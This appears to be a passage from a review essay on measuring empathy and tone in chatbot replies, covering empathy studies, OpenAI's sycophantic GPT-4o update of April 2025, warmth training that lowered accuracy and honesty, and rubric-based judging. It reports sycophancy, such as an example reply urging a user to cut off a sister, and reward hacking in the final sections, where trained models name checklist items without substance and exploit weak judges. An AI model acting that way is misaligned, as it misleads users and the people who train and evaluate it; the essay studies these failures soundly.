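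A checklist that gave one point for each tactic would not have predicted the ratings. The people used 5.5 different tactics per reply on average and the models between 5.1 and 5.5, yet readers preferred the models' replies. Length doesn't explain the preference either, because two of the three models wrote much shorter replies than the people. Readers may have liked the tactics the models chose, the order of the tactics or the wording. Gueorguieva and colleagues suggest that the template is responsible, but they didn't test whether changing the template changed the ratings.

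Replies from more recent models are also repetitive. When Kumar and colleagues had models including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 play the supporter in their practice conversations, the replies scored highly but were much more alike than people's replies. High scores don't require this similarity, since the people coached by a language model improved without using the template more often. However, about a quarter of their conversations repeated a three-word phrase from the coach's examples, such as "it sounds like".

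Ratings of single replies can't measure how people feel when they read the same template every day. Someone may find it comforting at first but mechanical by the tenth time.

### Empathy that users hardly noticed

Li, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change*, built three versions of a WhatsApp exercise coach based on GPT-4o. They told one version not to be empathetic, let the second respond as GPT-4o normally would, and gave the third instructions based on how healthcare professionals respond to patients. Participants used each version for a week at a time, in rotation, for six weeks.

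Gemini 2.5 Pro used EPITOME to score 237 of the conversations. The non-empathetic coach scored significantly lower on all three components, while the other two versions didn't differ significantly from each other. The 13 participants in the main analysis rated the coach's empathy at an average of 4.62 for the non-empathetic version, 4.79 for the standard one and 4.96 for the empathetic one, but these differences weren't significant. In exit interviews, many said they hadn't noticed a change, and one "did not think that it was about empathy".

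The results for exercise were mixed:

- Average daily steps were 4,741 with the non-empathetic coach, 5,217 with the standard one and 4,885 with the empathetic one. The differences weren't significant.
- Participants rated the non-empathetic coach's advice slightly more useful on average, again without a significant difference.
- Their intention to follow the advice, and their confidence that they could, rose faster with the empathetic coach than with the non-empathetic one. The difference was 0.011 points a day on a five-point scale, or about 0.08 a week.
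- Coaches' messages with stronger emotional reactions went with higher ratings of usefulness, but the correlation was only 0.25.

Li and colleagues conclude that empathy can influence people who don't consciously notice it, and so that ordinary users' ratings may underestimate its effects. That is possible, but the evidence is thin. The two significant trends were among many comparisons, and 20 of the 33 people who started are missing from the main analysis. With 13 participants, the study could easily have missed a real difference in perceived empathy.

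Another explanation is that EPITOME detected phrases that made little difference to people who wanted help walking more. Most of the 106 people who filled in the initial survey preferred a direct coach to an empathetic one. One participant who generally liked the empathetic version found its reflective questions overwhelming when stressed, so the value of an exploration may depend on the reader's state of mind.

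### The same words with a different label

A reply's effect also depends on who people think wrote it. Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, separated the effect of who wrote a message from the effect of who recipients thought wrote it. Messages by AI made recipients feel more heard than messages by people, but recipients felt less heard when they believed a message came from AI. Rubin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, ran nine studies with 6,282 participants and found that identical messages seemed more empathic, supportive and authentic when people thought a human had written them.

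The two effects can cancel out. *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) describes an experiment in which people felt equally heard by AI and human replies when both were accurately labelled. Given a choice, people still tend to want a human. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger and colleagues, 2026), participants chose a human to reply to them 57% to 62% of the time, according to Michael Inzlicht's website, but rated the AI replies as more empathic.

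A checklist that covers only the words must give identical messages identical scores. If people respond differently to identical messages, no such checklist can fully predict their responses, however many items it has. Walton made a similar point about paintings, which can look exactly alike and still differ aesthetically because of their history.

In one experiment reported in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labeled "human" as more empathic than advice labeled "AI" by 0.27 standard deviations. When half the advice has each label, this difference accounts for only about 2% of the variation in ratings, so a text checklist could ignore the label and still predict the ratings well.

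Other things on the screen can have a similar effect. In *Watching AI Think*, Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026) showed some users a short statement of the chatbot's "thinking" for five seconds before each reply. They used the same prompt to generate the replies in every condition, but users found the chatbot warmer and more empathic when the statement expressed emotional support than when they saw no statement.

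All replies from one chatbot have the same label, but a developer comparing them can ignore it only if it lowers every reply's rating by about the same amount. Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*, interviewed 21 chatbot users, most of whom thought that AI could understand and help them but couldn't share their feelings or care about them. Such users may welcome an accurate paraphrase from a chatbot and discount "I feel really sad for you". EPITOME also counts "I also have anxiety attacks at times" as a strong interpretation because sharing a similar experience can show understanding, but that sentence would be false if a chatbot wrote it.

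## The GPT-4o update of April 2025, when testers noticed a tone the metrics missed

Chatbot replies can also be too supportive. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users soon complained that it flattered them. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published a short account of what had gone wrong, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good.

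### What changed in training

OpenAI trains new versions of GPT-4o with reinforcement learning, using several reward signals that cover whether replies are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed the use of memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

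An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Someone asks for an opinion on a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a frank reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the primary signal has 80% of the weight and users' ratings have the rest, the frank reply wins by 0.74 to 0.58. If each has 50%, the flattering reply wins by 0.70 to 0.65, even though the scores from each signal haven't changed.

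### The decision to release

OpenAI checked the new model in four ways. It ran offline evaluations, which use fixed sets of prompts to test personality and skills such as mathematics and coding. It ran safety evaluations, which mostly covered harm by malicious users. It ran an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old one. Experienced model designers also talked with the model at length, a step staff call a "vibe check".

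The offline evaluations generally looked good, including those of behavior, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behavior "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it released the update because users had responded well.

By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that recent updates had made the personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", as Wccftech's *OpenAI pulls back ChatGPT update after users flag overly sycophantic behavior* reports. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which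 took about a day.

### How a supportive reply can be wrong

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI found that the April version also validated users' doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

Suppose someone has just quarreled with a sister and plans to tell her tonight that they will never speak again. A chatbot replies, "I feel so sad for you. It must have been humiliating to hear that from your own sister. Cutting her off tonight is the brave thing to do." The reply passes the items "is supportive" and "acknowledges the user's feelings". It would score about 4 out of 6 on EPITOME, for a strong emotional reaction and a strong interpretation. But the chatbot is encouraging a drastic step after hearing only one side of the quarrel.

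If the last sentence were "I'd wait a few days before deciding anything", the reply would still pass both items and get the same EPITOME score. The items cover how the reply responds to the person's feelings, which is the same in both versions. The versions differ in their stance on the decision those feelings have led to.

### An ignored impression or a missing item

In its second account of the update, OpenAI says the release was "the wrong call" and that the company should have paid closer attention to the testers. Commenting on that account, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was to let automated evaluations and A/B tests "overrule those vibe checks".

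That conclusion is reasonable for this release, but one incident is weak evidence for a general rule. OpenAI doesn't say how many testers were uneasy, or how often testers had been uneasy about updates that turned out well. If they had doubts about five updates and only one was bad, acting on those doubts would have stopped four good updates along with the bad one. Research on selection interviews found that people who can overrule a formula do so too often. The GPT-4o case is memorable partly because overruling the measurements would have been right.

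A missing checklist item also explains the failure. None of the evaluations OpenAI ran before releasing a model specifically tracked sycophancy. The company had discussed the risk for some time, and its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy, but OpenAI hadn't made it a release test. This is a simpler problem than the one Sibley saw, that no list of features could settle whether a vase is delicate.

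Such a test is feasible. In *FIGS* (2026), Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues used a language model to judge whether chatbots gave in to users over ten-turn conversations. On conversations set aside for testing, its scores agreed with human labels about as well as people had agreed with one another on a different set (weighted kappa of 0.63 versus 0.60).

A missing checklist item is easier to see after a failure than before one. The hands-on testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, so they may have noticed a symptom without identifying the problem. Even if their unease was too vague to block the release by itself, it could have prompted OpenAI to look for the cause and write a test for it.

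Users' approval is an overall judgment too, because a thumbs-up or a preference between two replies applies to whole replies. These judgments favored the bad update, so the incident also doesn't set overall judgments against checklist items. The same kind of thumbs ratings served as a reward signal in training and as part of the A/B test that informed the release decision. If users tend to reward agreement, training on their ratings makes a model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in an A/B test based on similar ratings.

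Unlike the users, the testers knew the Model Spec, and they spent much longer with the model. In its first account, OpenAI says it had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The *FIGS* results suggest why that matters. The judge cited 94% of the sycophantic failures after the chatbot's first reply, so someone who rates a single early reply would miss most of them.

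### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI promised to add a checklist item and to give overall impressions more weight. It said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let volunteers try some models early. It also committed to blocking releases over behavior problems, including problems with personality, based on "proxy measurements or qualitative signals", even when A/B tests look good. Its first account of the update had promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight and to offer several default personalities.

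Tone problems still reached users. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant update to make ChatGPT less 'cringe'* says the previous model could seem overbearing and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. A test for sycophancy might not have caught that. OpenAI's March 2026 announcement, *GPT‑5.3 Instant*, says that problems of tone and conversational flow "don't always show up in benchmarks" and that the update reflects user feedback. OpenAI was therefore still relying partly on users to find such problems after release.

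OpenAI's later safety documents make qualities other than tone a formal part of release decisions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that could block even internal use of the model. OpenAI introduced them, along with security controls, because of the model's hacking skills. The card also reports tests of whether the model discourages emotional reliance in users under 18. That is related to sycophancy, but a reply can discourage reliance and still be overbearing. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as a risk, but describes it in terms of influence operations and election interference. An outsider can't easily tell whether testers' impressions of tone have ever blocked a release.

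### Training models to be warmer

OpenAI has also said that it can make a chatbot warmer without making it sycophantic. In November 2025 a spokesperson told Axios that warmth and sycophancy "come from different behaviors in the model" and that the company can train and test them independently (*The risks of giving ChatGPT more personality*, 2025). ChatGPT later got a setting that lets users choose more or less warmth, according to the software-testing company TestDevLab.

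Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth can be changed on its own. They took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and had GPT-4o rewrite the chatbot's replies to be warmer while keeping their content. The instructions, given in their preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), included "acknowledging and validating their feelings" and preserving all factual details. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, on the rewritten replies.

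The warm models made more mistakes on questions with known answers. Error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on trivia. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, a warm model's answer to whether coughing can stop a heart attack might include "fascinating how it can sometimes provide relief".

The average increase was 7.4 points, and it depended on what else the user wrote:

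- When users expressed sadness, the warm models made 11.9 points more errors than the originals.
- When users stated a wrong belief along with the question, the difference was 11 points.
- When users expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it, the difference was only 5.2 points.

The paper's abstract gives increases of 10 to 30 points, well above most of these averages.

Warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. A developer who ran only those tests could have missed the problem, much as OpenAI's offline evaluations didn't detect sycophancy.

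Any further training can damage a model, so Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations with the replies rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better, which suggests that warmth was responsible. But the cold replies were direct and concise, which may suit factual questions. If conciseness offset some damage from training, the comparison would exaggerate the harm done by warmth.

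### A reply to the warmth experiments

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, added a control with no change of tone. They trained three small models on 15,870 conversations from the same source, using either the original replies or warm rewrites. These are the percentages of correct answers on three of the tests that Ibrahim and colleagues had used:

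| Test | Model | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconceptions | Llama | 74 | 65 | 65 |
| | Qwen | 82 | 73 | 76 |
| | DeepSeek | 73 | 70 | 71 |
| Trivia | Llama | 66 | 64 | 60 |
| | Qwen | 54 | 49 | 45 |
| | DeepSeek | 49 | 35 | 44 |
| Medicine | Llama | 59 | 57 | 56 |
| | Qwen | 66 | 63 | 62 |
| | DeepSeek | 68 | 58 | 59 |

Accuracy fell every time, whether the models were trained on warm replies or the original ones. The models trained on warm replies did worse in four of the nine comparisons, better in four and equally well in one. Shi and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to the mismatch between long conversations and short test questions.

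This seriously weakens the case that warmth itself causes factual errors, at least in small models. It is less informative about the larger models in the first study, which may be harder to damage by training. It also can't settle whether warmth increases sycophancy, because Shi and colleagues' models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before any training, which left little room for an increase.

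In a second experiment, Shi and colleagues used 4,803 examples that matched the tests more closely. Warm replies now did little harm to factual accuracy but reduced honesty, measured by whether a model under pressure contradicts what it otherwise treats as true. Honesty fell from 50% to 27% for Llama, from 31% to 22% for Qwen and from 68% to 55% for DeepSeek. When the researchers varied the tone by task, using warmth for emotional support and firmness where users might want agreement, all three models were more honest than with warmth everywhere. The experiment had no control that kept the original tone, so it can't show how much of the fall was due to warmth.

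Instructions can also change warmth and sycophancy together. Pulipaka and colleagues scored newer models separately for giving in to users and for failing to acknowledge their feelings and circumstances appropriately. They compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first, and with one that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth. Two of the models had these failure rates:

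| System prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy | Gemini 3.8 Flash: acknowledgment | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy | GPT-6 Astra: acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | under 2% | 8.2% | under 2% |

The third prompt supports part of OpenAI's claim, since it made both models much less sycophantic without making them colder. But Pulipaka and colleagues wrote it to do well on their own scoring rules, so it may work less well elsewhere. The second prompt didn't mention acknowledging feelings, and both models got much worse at it. A developer who measured only sycophancy would have picked that prompt and released a colder chatbot.

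## Summed checklists against overall judgments of AI responses

A developer can look for gaps in a checklist by comparing its totals with people's overall ratings of the same responses. Usually, a language model answers the checklist items for each response, a program adds up the answers, and researchers measure how closely the ranking by total matches the ranking by human rating.

Summed checklist scores can rank responses differently from people's overall ratings for four reasons. The checklist may have no item for something people care about, or it may give its items the wrong weights. The model answering the checklist may get some items wrong. People's ratings may also be inconsistent, in which case no checklist could match them well. A single agreement figure can't show which of these is responsible, but having people answer the items too narrows it down. If people's answers to the items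 don't match their overall ratings, the model's mistakes can't be the only reason.

### Two expert scores for the same response

Qin, Song and colleagues (2024) collected checklist scores and overall scores from the same experts for *InFoBench*, a benchmark of 500 instructions broken into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. An instruction to write ten hotel reviews and a summary, for example, has eight questions, including whether each review is one sentence long and whether five are positive and five negative. A response's checklist score is the share of questions answered yes.

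Three experts assessed five models' responses to 50 of the instructions. They gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5 before answering the checklist questions, so the questions couldn't influence the score. Their overall impression of a response could still have influenced their answers, which is known as a halo effect.

Qin and colleagues then compared pairs of responses to the same instruction, recording which response, if either, each expert scored higher. Kappa, a measure of agreement between the experts, was 0.28 when they gave overall scores and 0.53 when they answered yes-or-no questions. The checklist was clearly more reliable, but that doesn't show that its totals match people's overall judgments.

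### Comparing raters and comparing rubrics

Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, used the experts' scores to test two language models as judges. Each model gave overall scores and also answered the yes-or-no questions, either one at a time or all together. The figures are Kendall's tau:

| Scores compared | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
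|---|---|---|
| People's overall, model's overall | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| People's overall, model's items one at a time | 0.474 | 0.421 |
| People's overall, model's items together | 0.34 | 0.183 |
| People's items, model's items one at a time | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| People's items, model's items together | 0.167 | 0.166 |

The first three rows show results from the usual test. Both models matched people's overall scores best when they gave overall scores themselves. The advantage over answering items one at a time is small, and Huynh and colleagues don't report whether it could be due to chance.

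Huynh and colleagues suggest that item scores may do worse because they weight every item equally. That could explain the second and third rows, but it can't explain the last two, where people and the model answered the same items and the weights were the same. The difference in those rows must come from how they answered or from how tau treats ties.

Ties matter because people's item scores often tie, while the model's scores, which are based on probabilities, rarely do. Suppose people's scores for four responses are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5. The model also ranks the last response lowest but gives the other three slightly different scores. The model's order matches people's on all three pairs that people scored differently, but people tied the other three pairs, so this version of tau is 3 / √(3 × 6) = 0.71.

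In a separate comparison that left out the models, the experts' own overall scores and item scores agreed at about 0.53 to 0.55 (the paper gives two slightly different figures). So even without model errors, the summed item scores were far from a perfect guide to the overall score.

For student essays, people's holistic and analytic scores agreed at 0.591, 0.656 and 0.681 on three essay questions. These figures probably understate the agreement, for two reasons. One is the aggregation rule. Huynh and colleagues didn't add up the analytic scores. They counted one essay as better only if it scored at least as well on every criterion and higher on at least one. Take two essays with these invented scores:

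| | Ideas | Organization | Word choice | Fluency | Conventions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay A | 5 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 22 |
| Essay B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 16 |

Essay A has a much higher total, but neither essay is better under this rule because B scores higher on conventions such as spelling. The two rubrics also cover different things. Under the holistic rubric for the first essay question, readers were to ignore errors in spelling and grammar and assess awareness of the audience, which the analytic rubric left out. The two sets of scores came from different people as well. The figures are therefore weak evidence of how well a sum of suitable criteria would predict a holistic score.

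### Missing items

Breaking up a judgment can itself leave something out. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, asked language models whether a reference text fully supported an answer, partly supported it or didn't support it. An answer that was correct but incomplete counted as partly supported. One prompt told the judge to split the answer into separate claims and check each one. Another told it to assess the whole answer for correctness, completeness and unsupported detail. A third told it to split the reference into claims and check that the answer covered them. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, accuracy on three sets of questions was:

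| Question set | Split the answer | Judge the whole | Split the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 97.8% | 96.8% | 97.3% |
| ASQA | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| QAMPARI | 92.8% | 99.8% | 99.5% |

All four judges that Zhang tested did better on ASQA and QAMPARI when they judged the whole answer than when they split it into claims. Half the answers in those two sets gave only half of what was in the reference. Every claim in such an answer can pass, because a list made from the answer has no item for what the answer omits. A list made from the reference includes those items. The wrong answers in TruthfulQA were misconceptions that contradicted the reference, which checking claims one by one is well suited to finding.

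The ranking of the methods also depends on whether omissions should count. Zhang personally labeled 60 of the answers and rated nine as fully supported that were originally labeled partially supported. By that looser standard, splitting the answer did better than judging it whole, by only one or two answers. The study measures factual support, not tone, but a condolence letter could fail in a similar way if each sentence is kind but none mentions anything about the person who died.

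Better items can make a large difference. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, developed a method called Recursive Rubric Decomposition:

1. A language model reads the prompt and eight sample responses and proposes yes-or-no items.
2. If more than two of the samples pass an item, the model splits it into narrower ones, because an item that most responses pass does little to tell them apart.
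3. The method discards items that favor a weak model's responses over a stronger model's, as well as items that largely repeat others.
4. It stops after rejecting 15 proposals. By then a typical list has grown from about 7 items to 20.

The researchers tested the lists on pairs of responses. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, while Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) contains 10,200 choices by users of a chatbot comparison site. These are the percentages of pairs in which GPT-4o picked the better response:

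| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written from the prompt and sample responses | 66.8 | 64.7 |
| Refined, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Refined, weights adjusted for overlap | 73.3 | 73.7 |

The judge scored about 12 points lower on both tests with a rubric written from the prompt alone than with no rubric. Refining the rubric more than made up for this loss. However, half of the sample responses came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and they may have shown the rubric writer what a correct answer looked like. When all the samples came from GPT-4o, the best version scored only 62.3% on JudgeBench. Much of the gain on JudgeBench therefore came from seeing another model's answers.

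*RubricBench* (2026) separates missing or badly chosen items from judge error more directly. The same model judges responses twice, once with items it wrote and once with items people wrote, so any difference must come from the items. Models consistently did worse with their own items, and giving them more computing time didn't close the gap.

### Wrong weights

The choice of items seems to matter more than their weights, as it did in Dawes's comparisons. In Shen and colleagues' results, refined items with equal weights beat no rubric by 14.4 points on JudgeBench and 4.1 on PPE. Adjusting the weights added another 3.3 points on JudgeBench and 2.5 on PPE.

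The adjustment stops near-duplicates from counting several times. In Shen and colleagues' mathematical model, each item's verdict is a weak signal of which response is better, with some error. If m items are equally informative and the errors of every two items have a correlation of ρ, together they are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent items. Ten items whose errors correlate at 0.5 are worth 10 / 5.5 = 1.8. A rubric that asks separately whether a reply would make someone feel accepted, affirmed and validated gives one quality three votes, and those votes can outweigh a more important item that appears once.

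People have consistent views about which items matter more. For *TOWER* (Ziems, Zhang and Jiang, 2024), four students ranked the importance of InFoBench's questions within each instruction, and their rankings had an average correlation of 0.74. When a language model scored each question's importance directly, its scores correlated only 0.28 with the students' rankings. The correlation was 0.72 when the model instead arranged the questions in a tree, with basic requirements at the top and details below them. Questions on level 1 have a weight of 1, those on level 2 have a weight of 1/2, and so on.

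One example in the paper ranks "Is the generated text a letter?" above a question about whether the letter is warm and supportive. With just those two items, weighted 1 and 0.5, a cold letter scores 1 / 1.5 = 0.67. The order makes sense, since a text has to be a letter before it can be a warm one. But once every model can produce a letter, the difference readers notice is warmth, which has the lower weight.

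Ziems and colleagues also had people compare responses on which tree weights and equal weights disagreed most. In 68% of these comparisons, people preferred the response that tree weights favored. The choice of weights probably matters less in ordinary comparisons, where the two disagree less.

### Judge errors

Models often answer checklist items differently from people, and the way a developer asks the questions can widen the difference. Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o and Llama leaned heavily toward "yes" when they answered all the questions in one request. Answering each question separately made their answers more like people's. Qin and colleagues had also found that asking everything at once worked less well. Their judge, an early version of GPT-4, did best when it answered the questions in turn within one conversation.

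That judge gave the same answer as the majority of experts 89% of the time. Some of its errors were in counting, such as accepting a string of 17 characters as having 20. Others came from matching words. One response to a request for an eviction notice only restated the request, but the judge marked the notice as including the tenant's name because the name was in the text.

*Prosa* (Malaquias Junior, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) used three language models to judge 16 chatbots on about 1,000 real conversations in Brazilian Portuguese. With overall scores, the judges that differed most gave only 7 of the 16 chatbots the same rank. With yes-or-no items, they gave 14 the same rank, and all 16 after the researchers filtered out unhelpful items. Malaquias Junior and colleagues conclude that breaking the judgment into items matters more than which model does the judging, but several judges can agree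 and still be wrong.

This is good evidence that checklists make rankings of chatbots less dependent on the judge. It doesn't show that the rankings match people's, because the validation compares the three judge models only with one another. Each chatbot's score also averages hundreds of conversations, so many errors on single responses cancel out.

Checklists can also be reserved for cases where the judge is unsure. Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues (2025), in *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?*, had eight models judge each case ten times without a checklist, then added a checklist only where the ten verdicts varied too much. They tried six ways of writing the checklists, which gave 48 combinations of model and method.

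When the models chose between two responses, using checklists selectively helped significantly in 20 of the 48 combinations, far more than expected by chance. When they scored single responses from InFoBench, it made no significant difference in any combination. In both tasks the judge answered the checklist items and then gave its own verdict, so the study tests whether a checklist improves that verdict and doesn't measure how accurate a sum of the answers would be.

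### Inconsistent human ratings

The human ratings for the two tasks in Furuhashi and colleagues' study also differed greatly in quality. In the pairwise task, people agreed with one another more than 90% of the time. On InFoBench, the experts' overall scores correlated at only 0.35 for the easier instructions and 0.52 for the harder ones. It is hard to detect an improvement in a judge when the human ratings used for comparison vary so much.

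The formula for averaging essay readers gives the average of three such experts a reliability of about 0.62 for the easier instructions and 0.76 for the harder ones. Even a perfect measure of what the experts had in common would correlate with their average at only about 0.79 and 0.87, respectively. The agreement between the experts' own overall and item scores, a tau of about 0.54, corresponds to an ordinary correlation of about 0.75 if the scores follow a normal distribution. The comparison is rough because the scores don't quite follow one, and the agreement may be higher because the same expert gave both scores. Still, the comparison suggests that inconsistent overall ratings could account for much of the gap between the checklist and the overall scores.

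Huynh and colleagues found that GPT-4o's overall scores agreed with people's at 0.79 for responses that all three experts had scored the same, 0.56 where only two had, and 0.22 where all three differed. Part of that drop is due to noise in the experts' scores, but part is probably because some responses are harder for everyone to judge.

Inconsistent ratings can make a good item look useless. Furuhashi and colleagues removed checklist items one at a time and checked whether a small model's scores moved closer to people's. They also compared 158 of the generated items for InFoBench with the items that people had written. Human-written items matched 75 of the 102 generated items that had moved the model's scores away from people's, but only 29 of the 56 that had moved them closer.

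The experts may therefore have ignored requirements that InFoBench's writers considered part of the task when they gave overall scores. The small model may also have applied sound items badly. Furuhashi and colleagues take the result as a reason to define the criteria for human ratings more clearly, which is sensible for a requirement such as a 250-word limit. But if people don't care much about the limit, making them apply it would raise agreement with the checklist without making the checklist a better guide to what they like.

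Adding up items can also hide disagreement. In *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026), human raters of students' economics answers disagreed on most individual criteria but agreed considerably more on the total. Park and Han found the same with Korean essays, where the least reliable criteria were creativity and natural phrasing. So a total that raters agree on can include a style score that depends mostly on the rater.

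### Evidence on tone and style

Most of these studies measure whether a response is correct or follows instructions. Only 190 of the 2,966 labels on InFoBench's questions (6.4%) are for style, and Qin and colleagues don't report the experts' agreement on those questions separately. They also kept vague requirements out of the harder half of the benchmark by including only those that two experts agreed were clear. They describe words such as "helpful" and "appealing" as too subjective for people to agree on. The benchmark's high reliability comes partly from leaving out the kinds of requirement that make tone difficult to assess.

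The people whose choices make up PPE and the judges in *Prosa* could take tone into account, but neither study reports results for tone. A checklist could therefore do well on both by correctly assessing whether responses are accurate and follow instructions.

Two studies report figures for single criteria related to style. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared language models with people who had chosen between two responses on several criteria. The models agreed with the majority of people 78% to 84% of the time on which response better addressed the requirements, but only 50% (no better than guessing) to 66% of the time on which was more clearly executed. Clarity of execution is different from tone, but like tone, it requires a reader to judge the response as a whole.

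*Autorubric* gives a more favorable result. Gemini 3 Flash rated 100 chatbot conversations on six criteria, and its ratings of how natural the replies sounded had a weighted kappa of 0.72 with the reference labels. On naturalness and three other graded criteria, it matched the reference labels exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. However, the conversations and labels were both synthetic, and the researchers deliberately included mismatches such as replies that sounded natural but were factually wrong. Deliberate differences like these are probably easier to detect than those between two competent replies to the same user.

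## What happens when a model is trained on a sum of criteria

Most comparisons of summed checklists with overall judgments use responses from models that were not rewarded for satisfying the checklist. Training on the sum adds that reward. In 2026 several teams trained models this way and then graded their responses by other standards. Medical answers scored higher on rubrics but became worse in most other respects. The evidence on writing is more favorable, though nearly all of it comes from LLM judges.

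### From a score to a reward

In the usual training method, the model writes a group of responses to one prompt, often 8 or 16. A program scores each response with a weighted sum of the criteria, subtracts the group's average score and divides by the standard deviation. Training then makes the model more likely to write responses like those that scored above the average and less likely to write responses like those that scored below it.

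Suppose four responses score 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.4. The average is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.14, so the values used in training are about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The model moves toward whatever earned the first response its 0.8, whether that was a better diagnosis or an extra reminder to drink water.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) explains why the reminder is the more likely target. If pᵢ is the chance that the model passes item i, its expected score is:

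Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

The reward for passing an item doesn't depend on how hard the item is. Suppose a small model recognizes emergencies 40% of the time and mentions water 40% of the time, and the two items have equal weight. The model can mention water almost 100% of the time by adding one stock sentence, but recognizing more emergencies takes medical reasoning that it may not have.

This is an argument about the reward, and it doesn't prove that training will follow the incentive. To measure the incentive directly, the researchers edited an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed, in points out of 100:

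- Naming a checklist item without saying anything useful about it added 7.3 points.
- Recommending an unnecessary high-risk test added 0.3.
- Deleting the most important advice cost 0.9.
- Paraphrasing the answer added 1.1, which gives an idea of the noise.

An answer that lost its key advice but named one more checklist item would therefore come out about six points ahead.

### Judge errors and missing items

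A trained model can earn undeserved points because the judge makes errors or because the rubric leaves items out. Mahmoud and colleagues studied these two causes separately. They trained a small model on medical and science rubrics, using either a weak or a strong judge, and had three more capable models check the judge's verdicts.

With the weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the three checkers unanimously rejected 39% of the medical items it newly passed early in training and 65% by the end. With the strong judge, the figure stayed between 15% and 21%. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They passed responses that met only part of a requirement, credited claims the response only implied, or accepted content that was on topic but didn't meet the requirement. Models two and four times as large learned to exploit the weak judge to the same extent.

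A better judge can't make up for missing items. After training with the strong judge, the three checkers preferred the trained model's medical answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric. Without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. They also rated the answers from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
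| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 characters to 5,800. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the choice of rubric items caused this. Items that require an answer to contain something had 90.2% of the weight, and items about avoiding errors or unwanted content had only 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or tedious.

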